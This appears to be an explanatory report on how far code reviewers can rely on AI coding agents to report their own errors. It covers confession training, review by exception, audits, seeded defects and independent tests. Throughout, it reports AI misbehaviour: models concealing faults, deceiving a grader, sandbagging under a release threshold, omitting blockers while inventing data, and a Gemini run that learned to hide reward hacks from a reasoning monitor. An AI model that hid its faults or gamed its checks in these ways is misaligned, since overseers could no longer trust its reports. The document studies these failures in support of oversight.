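The same headline figure could come from a model that reports 91% of its faults (first row) or one that reports 12% (last row). These percentages are the hit rates in the break-even formula. The risk after silence varies much less, from 8.1% to 4.4%, partly because the starting risks differ. Silence lowers the risk from 50% to 8.1% in the first row but only from 5% to 4.4% in the last, which gives a reviewer almost no reason to check less carefully.

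Averaging the rate of concealed misbehavior over several tests can also hide differences in how much a model discloses. Suppose a model misbehaves in 80% of its answers on one test and conceals 5% of those faults, while on another it misbehaves in 5% of its answers and conceals 80% of those faults. On each test, 4% of all answers contain concealed misbehavior, so the average is also 4% and doesn't show that the model disclosed most of its faults on the first test and concealed most of them on the second.

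OpenAI chose tests that would make the model misbehave, so faulty answers were probably common, and the true share of unreported faults may be nearer the top of the table. But even a correct hit rate from these tests would not apply directly to a team's pull requests, which contain other kinds of fault.

### Faults the model has not noticed

When the confession-trained model failed to confess, it was almost always because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model, in OpenAI's words, "simply didn't realize it had made a mistake". The researchers found this reassuring because it means the model was rarely trying to mislead anyone.

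Many bugs are mistakes that the programmer didn't notice. Someone who writes `>` instead of `>=` usually believes the line is right, and the coding agents in *FeatureArc* rarely noticed their earlier errors. An AI's self-report should therefore be most complete for deliberate shortcuts and least complete for ordinary mistakes, so a code reviewer has less reason to be reassured by it.

How complete a self-report is can depend heavily on the mix of shortcuts and unnoticed mistakes. In an invented example, 100 changes are faulty, 20 because the agent took a shortcut and 80 because it made a mistake without noticing. The agent admits 95% of the shortcuts in its report and finds 10% of the mistakes because writing the report makes it look again. It therefore discloses 27 of the 100 faulty changes.

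| | Faulty changes | Reported | Share reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate shortcuts | 20 | 19 | 95% |
| Unnoticed mistakes | 80 | 8 | 10% |
| All | 100 | 27 | 27% |

A test made up mostly of shortcuts would show a hit rate near 95%, while the reviewer of these changes would face a rate of 27%, even though the agent is equally honest in both cases. If the agent's report doesn't mention a switched-off test, that is fairly good evidence that the agent didn't switch one off, but a report that doesn't mention wrong results for unusual inputs is much weaker evidence that there are none.

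Barak and colleagues acknowledge that the rigid format may miss problems that nobody thought to ask about. The model writes the list of objectives itself, so if the list omits what happens when an order is missing, the report won't include a verdict on that case. A reviewer could find missing requirements by comparing the list with the original request, but many security flaws concern things the request didn't mention.

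Barak and colleagues also tested whether confessions helped an AI monitor, a second model that reads a model's output to detect specific behaviour. The monitor often did worse with the confession than with the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Sometimes the confession helped. Most of these tests were about whether a hint or bias had influenced the answer, which confessions are not designed to reveal because they report on compliance. The researchers expect tests of cheating to give a fairer comparison.

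### Honesty or thoroughness

Training changed the confessions in follow-up work by Barak and colleagues, which used a somewhat improved version of the method. They sorted the confessions into five groups, ranging from those that identified the bad behaviour as a failed objective to those that denied it. After training, the model was much more likely to identify its bad behaviour as a failure, where earlier its confessions had often expressed uncertainty. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, because most of those confessions were already correct.

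Sam Marks, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic whose group has worked on similar training, doubts that this improvement is due to honesty. He thinks honesty training carries over to new situations only if it includes cases in which the model would otherwise have lied. OpenAI's training tasks didn't particularly encourage false confessions, and GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well without any training. Wu added that the researchers had also examined the untrained model's failures and found no deliberate omissions. If the model wasn't hiding anything before training, it can't have improved by hiding less. Marks guesses that it had become more thorough or better at writing this kind of report.

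Wu replied that this might be true but honesty could also have improved. He pointed to the word-count experiment, in which the model learned to deceive one grader while becoming more candid with the other. He also argued that trying harder to find the right answer is close to being honest for most purposes.

A run in which a model learns the same word-count trick without confession training would settle whether that training caused the improvement. Barak expected that this model's confessions would get no more accurate, while Marks thought they might improve anyway. The researchers had not done this run when they discussed it. The experiment therefore shows that confessions can improve while a model learns to cheat, but not how much of the improvement came from rewarding them.

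Marks's explanation would be good news for code review, because if most unreported bugs are ones the agent hasn't noticed, a more thorough agent will report more of them. Making the agent more honest won't have that effect unless it also gets better at noticing bugs.

Thorough self-reports can have drawbacks, however. Wu mentioned that the grader tended to prefer longer confessions, and that on some tests the trained model confessed slightly more often to things it had not done. A long report with several false admissions would take reviewers time to check and might narrow their attention, as ChatGPT's reviews seemed to do in Tufano's experiment.

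Results on one test got worse with training. The test measured sandbagging (doing badly on purpose), and in it the model was told that its developers would not release it if it scored above 50%. In most of the new failures, the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not say it had done so to stay under the limit. Barak and colleagues regard these as borderline cases.

The reason behind a fault can matter a great deal to a reviewer, though, because it can show where else in the change to look. If an agent reports only "The refund test is switched off", the reviewer knows to check one line in one file. If the agent adds that it switched the test off because it could not make it pass, the reviewer also has reason to suspect the refund code, and perhaps to look for other tests that the agent had trouble passing.

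### When the report is "this is fine"

Critics' second objection to confessions is that reports with no admission are hard to check. A grader can easily check "I cheated here" because the reported fault has a location, but to check "this is fine" it has to search the whole answer for faults, which is as hard as judging the work without a report. The same is true of a report that admits a trivial fault and describes it as the worst one.

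For a subtle fault, *q* in the earlier inequality is close to 1, because the grader will nearly always accept the denial. One critic imagined a grader with a 0.1% chance of noticing some complicated tampering and a 5% chance of misunderstanding a truthful explanation of it. A model that confesses would then be 50 times as likely to lose its reward as one that stays silent, so training would favour silence.

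OpenAI's method is vulnerable to this problem because the grader has no labels showing whether the model complied. Training without labels lets OpenAI use the method on any task, but when the model and the grader miss the same bug, a report that wrongly says there are no problems gets the highest score.

Barak answered that developers can give the grader more computing time than the model it grades, and can penalize that model heavily for omitting any tampering or close judgement call. He also said that a model that can't predict exactly what the grader will notice takes a risk whenever it hides something, while a confession backed by evidence is nearly always safe.

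The second answer is persuasive for crude cheating but weaker for the 0.1% case, where the model could stay silent without being caught. Developers might also train on tasks where they have planted an opportunity to cheat, so they know what an honest report should contain. As with seeding defects in code, the planted cases may differ from the ones that arise in real work.

None of these remedies helps when the model mistakenly judges its code to be free of a bug. Its report is then wrong but not dishonest, and the reviewer receives an all-clear that neither the model nor the grader could have recognised as false.

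### Obstacles that newer models left out

Later models do not necessarily disclose more. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the two models, released in November 2026, did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. But in two tests they more often failed to mention that something, such as a missing file, had blocked their work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses this problem under "Blocker Deception".

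Suppose an agent has to update shipping fees from a price list and cannot find the file. It might make up plausible fees and report that the update is complete. The code would run and the tests might pass. A reviewer who doesn't know the right fees could hardly tell from the edited lines that these were made up, and may find out only if the agent says so in its report.

OpenAI found that adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. An instruction to mention obstacles can't give the agent information about a file it never looked for, so if the instruction works, the agent probably already had the information and left it out, or needed only a prompt to recognise that it mattered. These omissions would then differ from the confused failures in the confession tests and be easier to fix.

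The remedy also makes the completeness of a report depend on the software the model runs in. A team that runs the same model in another tool, without such instructions, may get reports that look the same but leave out more. Reviewers who have learned how far to trust one version of an agent when it reports no errors may be wrong about the next version, as the British mammogram readers were when their software became less reliable without their knowledge.

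### A penalty that taught silence

Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training accident that shows how a model can come to take more shortcuts while mentioning them less. The shortcuts were cases of reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without really doing the task, for example by writing code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. A penalty meant to discourage these shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

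Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives figures from a small training run that was not part of any released model. During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

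Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half. The table combines the figures. The starting number of hacks is set to 100, and hacks are assumed to have increased in proportion to the signs of them.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Hacks not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| All hacks | 100 | 126 |

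By this estimate, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled. Mentioned hacks fell by about 10%, while hacking words fell by 61%, perhaps because the model still referred to its hacks but in fewer or milder terms.

Google also had a comparable run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline. But this was one small run, and it only covered the reasoning a model writes before it answers, which a reviewer of its code may never see. The same penalty could affect a report written for the reviewer differently.

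Still, Google's accident did the reverse of OpenAI's confession training, which does not penalise a model for admitting a fault. Google's run penalised the model for text that revealed one. A company could repeat this mistake without involving the reasoning, by training its agents on whether reviewers accept their pull requests. Many of the practitioners surveyed by Rahman and colleagues said they would block an AI-authored change over an unresolved doubt. If agents learned from those decisions, each block would penalise the agent for stating a doubt, and the easiest way to avoid the penalty would be to leave the doubt out.

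## Oversight that depends on the AI reporting its own errors

An agent that doesn't report its doubts does the most harm under review by exception, where people read only the changes that an AI flags. Nobody reads the unflagged changes, so *u* in the break-even formula is zero by design, and people can't catch a larger share of the defects than the AI flags.

### The case for review by exception

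In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) proposes that a separate agent review the code that agents write. People would step in only when an agent flags uncertainty or a change crosses a set risk threshold. They would still approve high-risk changes, new designs, and regulated code for which a named person is legally responsible.

Monperrus argues that requiring human review of AI code gives little assurance. An AI can write hundreds of lines that look right but contain subtle errors, and a person reading the edits on a screen will have trouble finding them. Careful checking takes more effort than reviewers can give, so they approve the change because the code looks correct and the tests pass. Faster agents also lengthen the review queue and make reviews more hurried.

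The other argument is about the time review takes. Developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on it, and Monperrus expects that to stay the same while the number of defects that only a person would catch keeps shrinking. Agents could also serve the other purposes of review, such as enforcing a common style and explaining new code to the rest of the team.

This is a position paper with no new data, but Yang and colleagues' benchmark of review agents supports the point about shrinking numbers. The best agent in February 2026 found 47.7% of the bugs, and the best in July found 71.9%. Each review by the July agent cost about $3 and took about ten minutes.

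The same benchmark gives another reason for caution, beyond the agents' weaker results on private code. On a task from Selenium, a tool for testing websites, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request description both stated the intended behaviour, which the code failed to implement. The author's account can therefore mislead a reviewing agent just as it can mislead a person, and the agent's approval is then not an independent check.

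Yang and colleagues conclude that a project can skip human review only for narrow changes with minor consequences. Their benchmark doesn't establish how well review by exception would work, because it measures whether an agent identified a bug. Under review by exception, an agent that missed a bug but expressed doubt about the change would still bring in a person.

### When the reviewing agent is unsure

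Monperrus acknowledges that people usually say when they are unsure, while an AI may silently approve the change. One proposed remedy is to train reviewing agents to abstain when they don't know. Another is to have several agents review each change and require all of them to agree.

Kaddour and colleagues' experiment shows that agents in early 2026 were far from abstaining reliably. If a team had accepted every patch that the reviewing agent gave at least a 70% chance of success, about 72% of the failing patches would have gone through unread. Telling the agents to look for bugs first cut that to 45% but raised the cost of each review from $0.23 to $0.52.

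Relying on agreement between models was no safer. The experiment's three models predicted the outcome of each task before attempting it. They all agreed on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. Newer models may do better.

In Yang and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol found 57.3% of the bugs in its first five comments. Merging its review with reviews by two other models raised this to 59.8%, at about three and a half times the cost. Merging three reviews by GPT-5.6 Sol raised it slightly more, to 60.8%. The models may therefore miss many of the same bugs, although the agent that merged the reviews could have dropped some correct findings.

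Some faults give an agent no sign that anything is wrong. In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026), an agent carried out tasks in business software by writing code. It almost always reported success, whether its solution was good, mediocre or wrong. A misspelled field name produced an error message that the agent could act on, but a breach of company policy often produced none. An agent that charges the wrong shipping fee likewise gets no error message, because the program runs normally.

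### A cautious version at Meta

Meta already uses a form of review by exception. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called RADAR, which has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000.

RADAR puts most AI-written changes through several filters. A risk model estimates how likely each change is to cause a failure in a live product. The change must rank among the safest 20%, or the safest 50% for types of task with a good record. An AI reviewer must then place every edit in a safe category, such as removing unused code, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. Finally, the change must pass automatic checks. For Meta's main coding agent, a type of task qualifies only if its changes have caused no failures in live products in the past 60 days.

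Developers reverted RADAR-reviewed changes a third as often as other changes, and these changes caused failures in live products a fiftieth as often. Much of that difference could come from choosing safe changes for RADAR to review. Adams and colleagues give the example of a risk model that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause failures. The other 90% would contain the remaining 40% of failure-causing changes, so an unflagged change would be less than a thirteenth as likely to cause a failure as a flagged one, regardless of who reviewed it. RADAR selects from an even safer group of changes.

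The results still show that a company can merge hundreds of thousands of carefully chosen changes this way without a visible rise in failures. They are much weaker evidence that a company can rely on an agent to report its own errors, because RADAR's risk model is separate from the agent that wrote the code and can send a change to a human reviewer even when the agent has detected no problem.

### Sending doubtful cases to people

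Review by exception also assumes that people will do better than the AI on the cases it flags. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested this outside programming. GPT-5-mini, a small model, and 420 people recruited online answered questions on general knowledge, science, long texts and deceptive AI behaviour.

On 952 test questions, the AI was right 68.9% of the time, and the majority answer of the people who saw each question was right 49.9% of the time. Using people's answers when the AI was unsure raised accuracy only to 69.3%. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions, and the AI's confidence was not a reliable guide to which ones. On the questions about deception, its confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

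Another 46 people answered the questions the AI was least confident about, after seeing its two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. The table shows how often individuals were right.

| | Unaided | After seeing the AI's two answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (46 questions) | 43.5% | 60.9% |
| AI wrong (76 questions) | 19.3% | 24.6% |
| All 122 questions | 28.4% | 38.3% |

The suggestions helped significantly only when the AI was right. When it was wrong, people still adopted its suggestion 61% of the time. They were right in 22% of those cases, compared with 29% when they rejected the suggestion.

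Xu and colleagues see this as over-reliance. However, on questions the AI got wrong, people did no worse with its suggestions than they had unaided, so the suggestions may just have replaced one wrong answer with another. It is clearer that people rarely corrected the AI, since they were right 38.3% of the time with its suggestions and the AI alone was right on 37.7% of the same questions.

Developers who know a project will probably correct an AI more often than strangers do when answering science questions. But if a team sends a reviewer a doubtful change with the agent's verdict attached, the reviewer may still do little more than repeat that verdict.

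### The thousand changes under review by exception

The invented example of 1,000 changes, in which the AI flags 60 of the 100 defects, shows both the appeal and the danger of relying on the AI to report its own errors. The table assumes that reviewers confirm every flagged defect and that a full-strength review finds half of the other 40.

| What people read | Changes read | Defects caught |
|---|---|---|
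| Everything, with no flags to guide them | 1,000 | 50 |
| Flagged changes only | 150 | 60 |
| Flagged changes and a random tenth of the silent ones | 235 | 62 |
| Everything, but finding only 14% of the unflagged defects | 1,000 | 66 |
| Everything, still finding 50% of the unflagged defects | 1,000 | 80 |

Reading only the flagged changes catches more defects than reading every change without flags, for about a seventh of the work. Reading the unflagged changes as well catches 20 more defects if reviewers read them with full care, or one for every 42 changes read. If reviewers find only 14% of the unflagged defects, the rough estimate from Tufano's experiment, they catch about six more, or one for every 150 changes read. In that case Monperrus's complaint about token human review is reasonable, because the team reads 850 more changes and finds few defects.

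But these figures depend on the 60% hit rate. If the AI flagged 30% of the defects, reading only the flagged changes would catch 30, fewer than the 50 that reviewers would find without any flags. At the 2% implied by *FeatureArc*, it would catch two. A team that reads only flagged changes may not notice a low hit rate, because its reviewers see only the defects that the AI flagged.

Teams can combine the AI's report with other safeguards. The table compares five of them.

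| Safeguard | How it should help | Main cost | Evidence on code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random audits | Estimate how many defects the silent changes contain | Careful reading of mostly sound code | Rests on sampling arithmetic |
| Seeded defects | Measure what share of defects reviewers or automatic checks catch | Making the defects and removing them afterwards | Tested on AI reviewers and automatic checks |
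| Report shown after a first human pass | Lets reviewers search before the report directs their attention | A second look at each change | Proposed; related trials measured other things |
| Statement of what the agent checked | Reveals gaps that silence would hide | Reading the statement and verifying it | Proposed |
| Independent tests | Find faults whether or not the agent noticed them | Writing and maintaining the tests | Tested, with clear gaps |

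### Random audits

In the example, a random tenth of the silent changes is 85 changes, and reviewers find about two of the roughly four defects in them. This barely raises the total number of defects found, so the audit is mainly useful for estimating how many defects the AI did not flag. At a 50% detection rate, finding two defects suggests there are four in the sample and about 40 in all the silent changes. The team can then work out that the AI flagged about 60 of 100 defects.

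One audit of this size is very imprecise. If a batch has 40 hidden defects, the audit will find none about one time in eight, and the team might conclude that changes the AI didn't flag are safe. About one time in seven it will find four or more, which would put the estimate at 80 or more hidden defects. Over ten batches of 1,000 changes, the audits would usually find between 11 and 29 defects in total. That puts the estimate between 22 and 58 hidden defects per batch, which is precise enough to tell a useful flagging system from a nearly useless one.

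The sample has to be random. If auditors choose the silent changes that look suspicious, they will probably catch more defects, but they can't estimate the total number of defects from what they find. They should also read the code without seeing the agent's report, because the report may weaken the audit just as it may weaken ordinary review.

A team also needs to know what share of defects its auditors miss. If the auditors find 10 hidden defects and the team assumes they catch half, it will estimate a total of 20. If they catch only a quarter, the actual total is 40.

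### Seeded defects

A team can measure how many defects its auditors miss by planting some and counting those the auditors don't find. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) describes such a test of automated checks, with 65 defects planted in scientific code and 69 sound changes for comparison. The automated checks let 47 defects through. An AI reviewer then rejected 46 of those, 44 for the right reason.

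When the researchers compared different models as the reviewer, the models detected between 31 and 46 of the 47 defects and wrongly rejected between 0 and 40 of the 69 sound changes. The three models that detected the most defects also rejected the most sound changes. A team that planted only defects would have chosen one of these three without seeing how much sound code it rejected.

The same method, planting defects, could measure how carefully people review changes when the AI reports no errors. It might also make them more careful, because people are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare. In the example, only 4.7% of the changes with no reported errors are defective. Planting defects in 45 of the 810 sound ones would bring the share back to 10%. That this would keep code reviewers searching is a guess based on visual experiments. Reviewers would also spend time on the planted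 defects, and any that nobody removed could reach customers.

Planted defects may be easier or harder to find than real ones, so the measured rate is only approximate. Defects copied from the project's own past failures should give a better estimate than invented ones.

### Code first, report second

Tufano and colleagues did not test their advice to read the code before an automated review. A similar order helped overall in Kunar's mammography experiment, but it did not clearly help on images without marks. Those images correspond to code defects that the AI does not report, so this order may help least where reviewers need it most.

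*Review the Code, Not the Story* (2026) also only proposes a related change, in this case for scientific papers. A journal or conference would run the authors' code and generate its own account of the results for reviewers. The authors could correct the code or send a reply, but couldn't edit the account to hide a limitation. Similarly, a separate tool could describe what the code in a pull request does, and the reviewer would read that description before the agent's own.

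In an experiment that Tufano and colleagues cite, Fregnan and colleagues had 106 people review a code change and varied the position of the files. People were more likely to find a bug in a file that they saw early. An agent's list of known issues could therefore make reviewers less likely to find bugs in other files, even if they intend to read everything, because the list sends them to the files with known issues first.

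*AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports randomised trials at Meta that varied what code reviewers saw. When a reviewer commented on a change, an AI tool wrote a patch to address the comment. Showing these patches to reviewers made reviews take 5.5% longer, because reviewers felt responsible for checking them too. The slowdown disappeared when Meta showed the patches in full only to the code's author and collapsed them for reviewers, who could still open them.

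These results make it practical to hide AI material until a reviewer asks for it. They concern time, so they don't show whether reviewers found more defects. Reviewers can also usually ignore a suggested patch safely, but not an admission of error.

### Statements of what the agent checked

A list of known issues doesn't show which code the agent tested and which it never considered. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) recommends that each pull request include a "confidence card" listing the plan the agent followed, its main assumptions, the alternatives it considered and the unusual cases it knows about.

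Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues (2026) propose a stricter format in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*. The summary would cite evidence for each claim, such as a file, a line number or a measurement. It would also mark low-confidence claims and show conflicting findings. An agent suggesting a patch would state what the patch changes and what it leaves unchanged. Neither paper tests whether such statements make reviewers more careful.

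For the shipping function, an agent might write, "Tested orders of $20 and $80." A reviewer who knows that free shipping starts at $50 can see that the agent didn't test an order of exactly $50, even though it reported no error.

The statement will be least useful if the agent writes it from memory. An agent that had thought of the $50 case would probably have tested it, so its list of "cases not tested" may omit the one that matters, as the list of objectives in a confession can. A program that records which tests ran and with what values avoids this problem, and its record can't overstate what was tested.

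Even an accurate record can reassure people too much. In Yang and colleagues' benchmark, review agents opened the file containing the bug in 95.6% of their runs but identified the bug in only 56.2%. In most of the reviews that missed the bug, the agent could truthfully have reported that it read every changed file.

A record should also cover what the agent did outside the code. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that the effects of an agent's actions may never appear in the finished code. For example, an agent might delete a test database or send a file to an outside service. The paper also cites usage data from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, showing that experienced users more often let it act without asking for approval but also interrupted it more often. They may have been deciding for themselves when to step in instead of waiting for the agent to flag a problem.

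### Independent tests

*Beyond Code Generation* (2026) asks what independent evidence remains when one model writes a change and another approves it. The paper recommends more checks for riskier changes. A high-risk change might need static analysis, tests written by people as well as by AI, and a trial release to a few users, while a documentation change might need very little.

A test can catch a mistake whether or not the agent noticed it. If someone other than the agent writes a test for an order of exactly $50, the test will fail as long as the code contains `>`, regardless of what the agent wrote in the pull request description. Independent tests are therefore the best defence against errors the agent missed, but only for the cases someone thought to test.

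*From Delegation to Action Approval* cites a study in which developers found unfamiliar AI-written code hard to review and sometimes treated passing tests as evidence that it was correct. Formal verification, a mathematical check that code meets a written specification, can also give reviewers false confidence. In *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026), researchers planted defects in 12 small programs, and all 12 still passed the formal check because it didn't cover the faulty behaviour. Separate AI audits found ten of the defects and accepted all 12 sound versions. With so few programs, the true detection rate could be anywhere from 55% to 95%.

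Teams can also check that their tests work. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) quotes a developer who said, "I don't trust a test just because it passes." The developer recreated particular failures to confirm that the matching checks would catch them.

In that project, one audit also stopped running without reporting a failure. Another report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that had produced a result, so it left out missing checks. If ten of 100 checks stopped running and the other 90 passed, such a report would show a pass rate of 100%. The team could detect missing checks by comparing the number of results with the number of checks that should have run.
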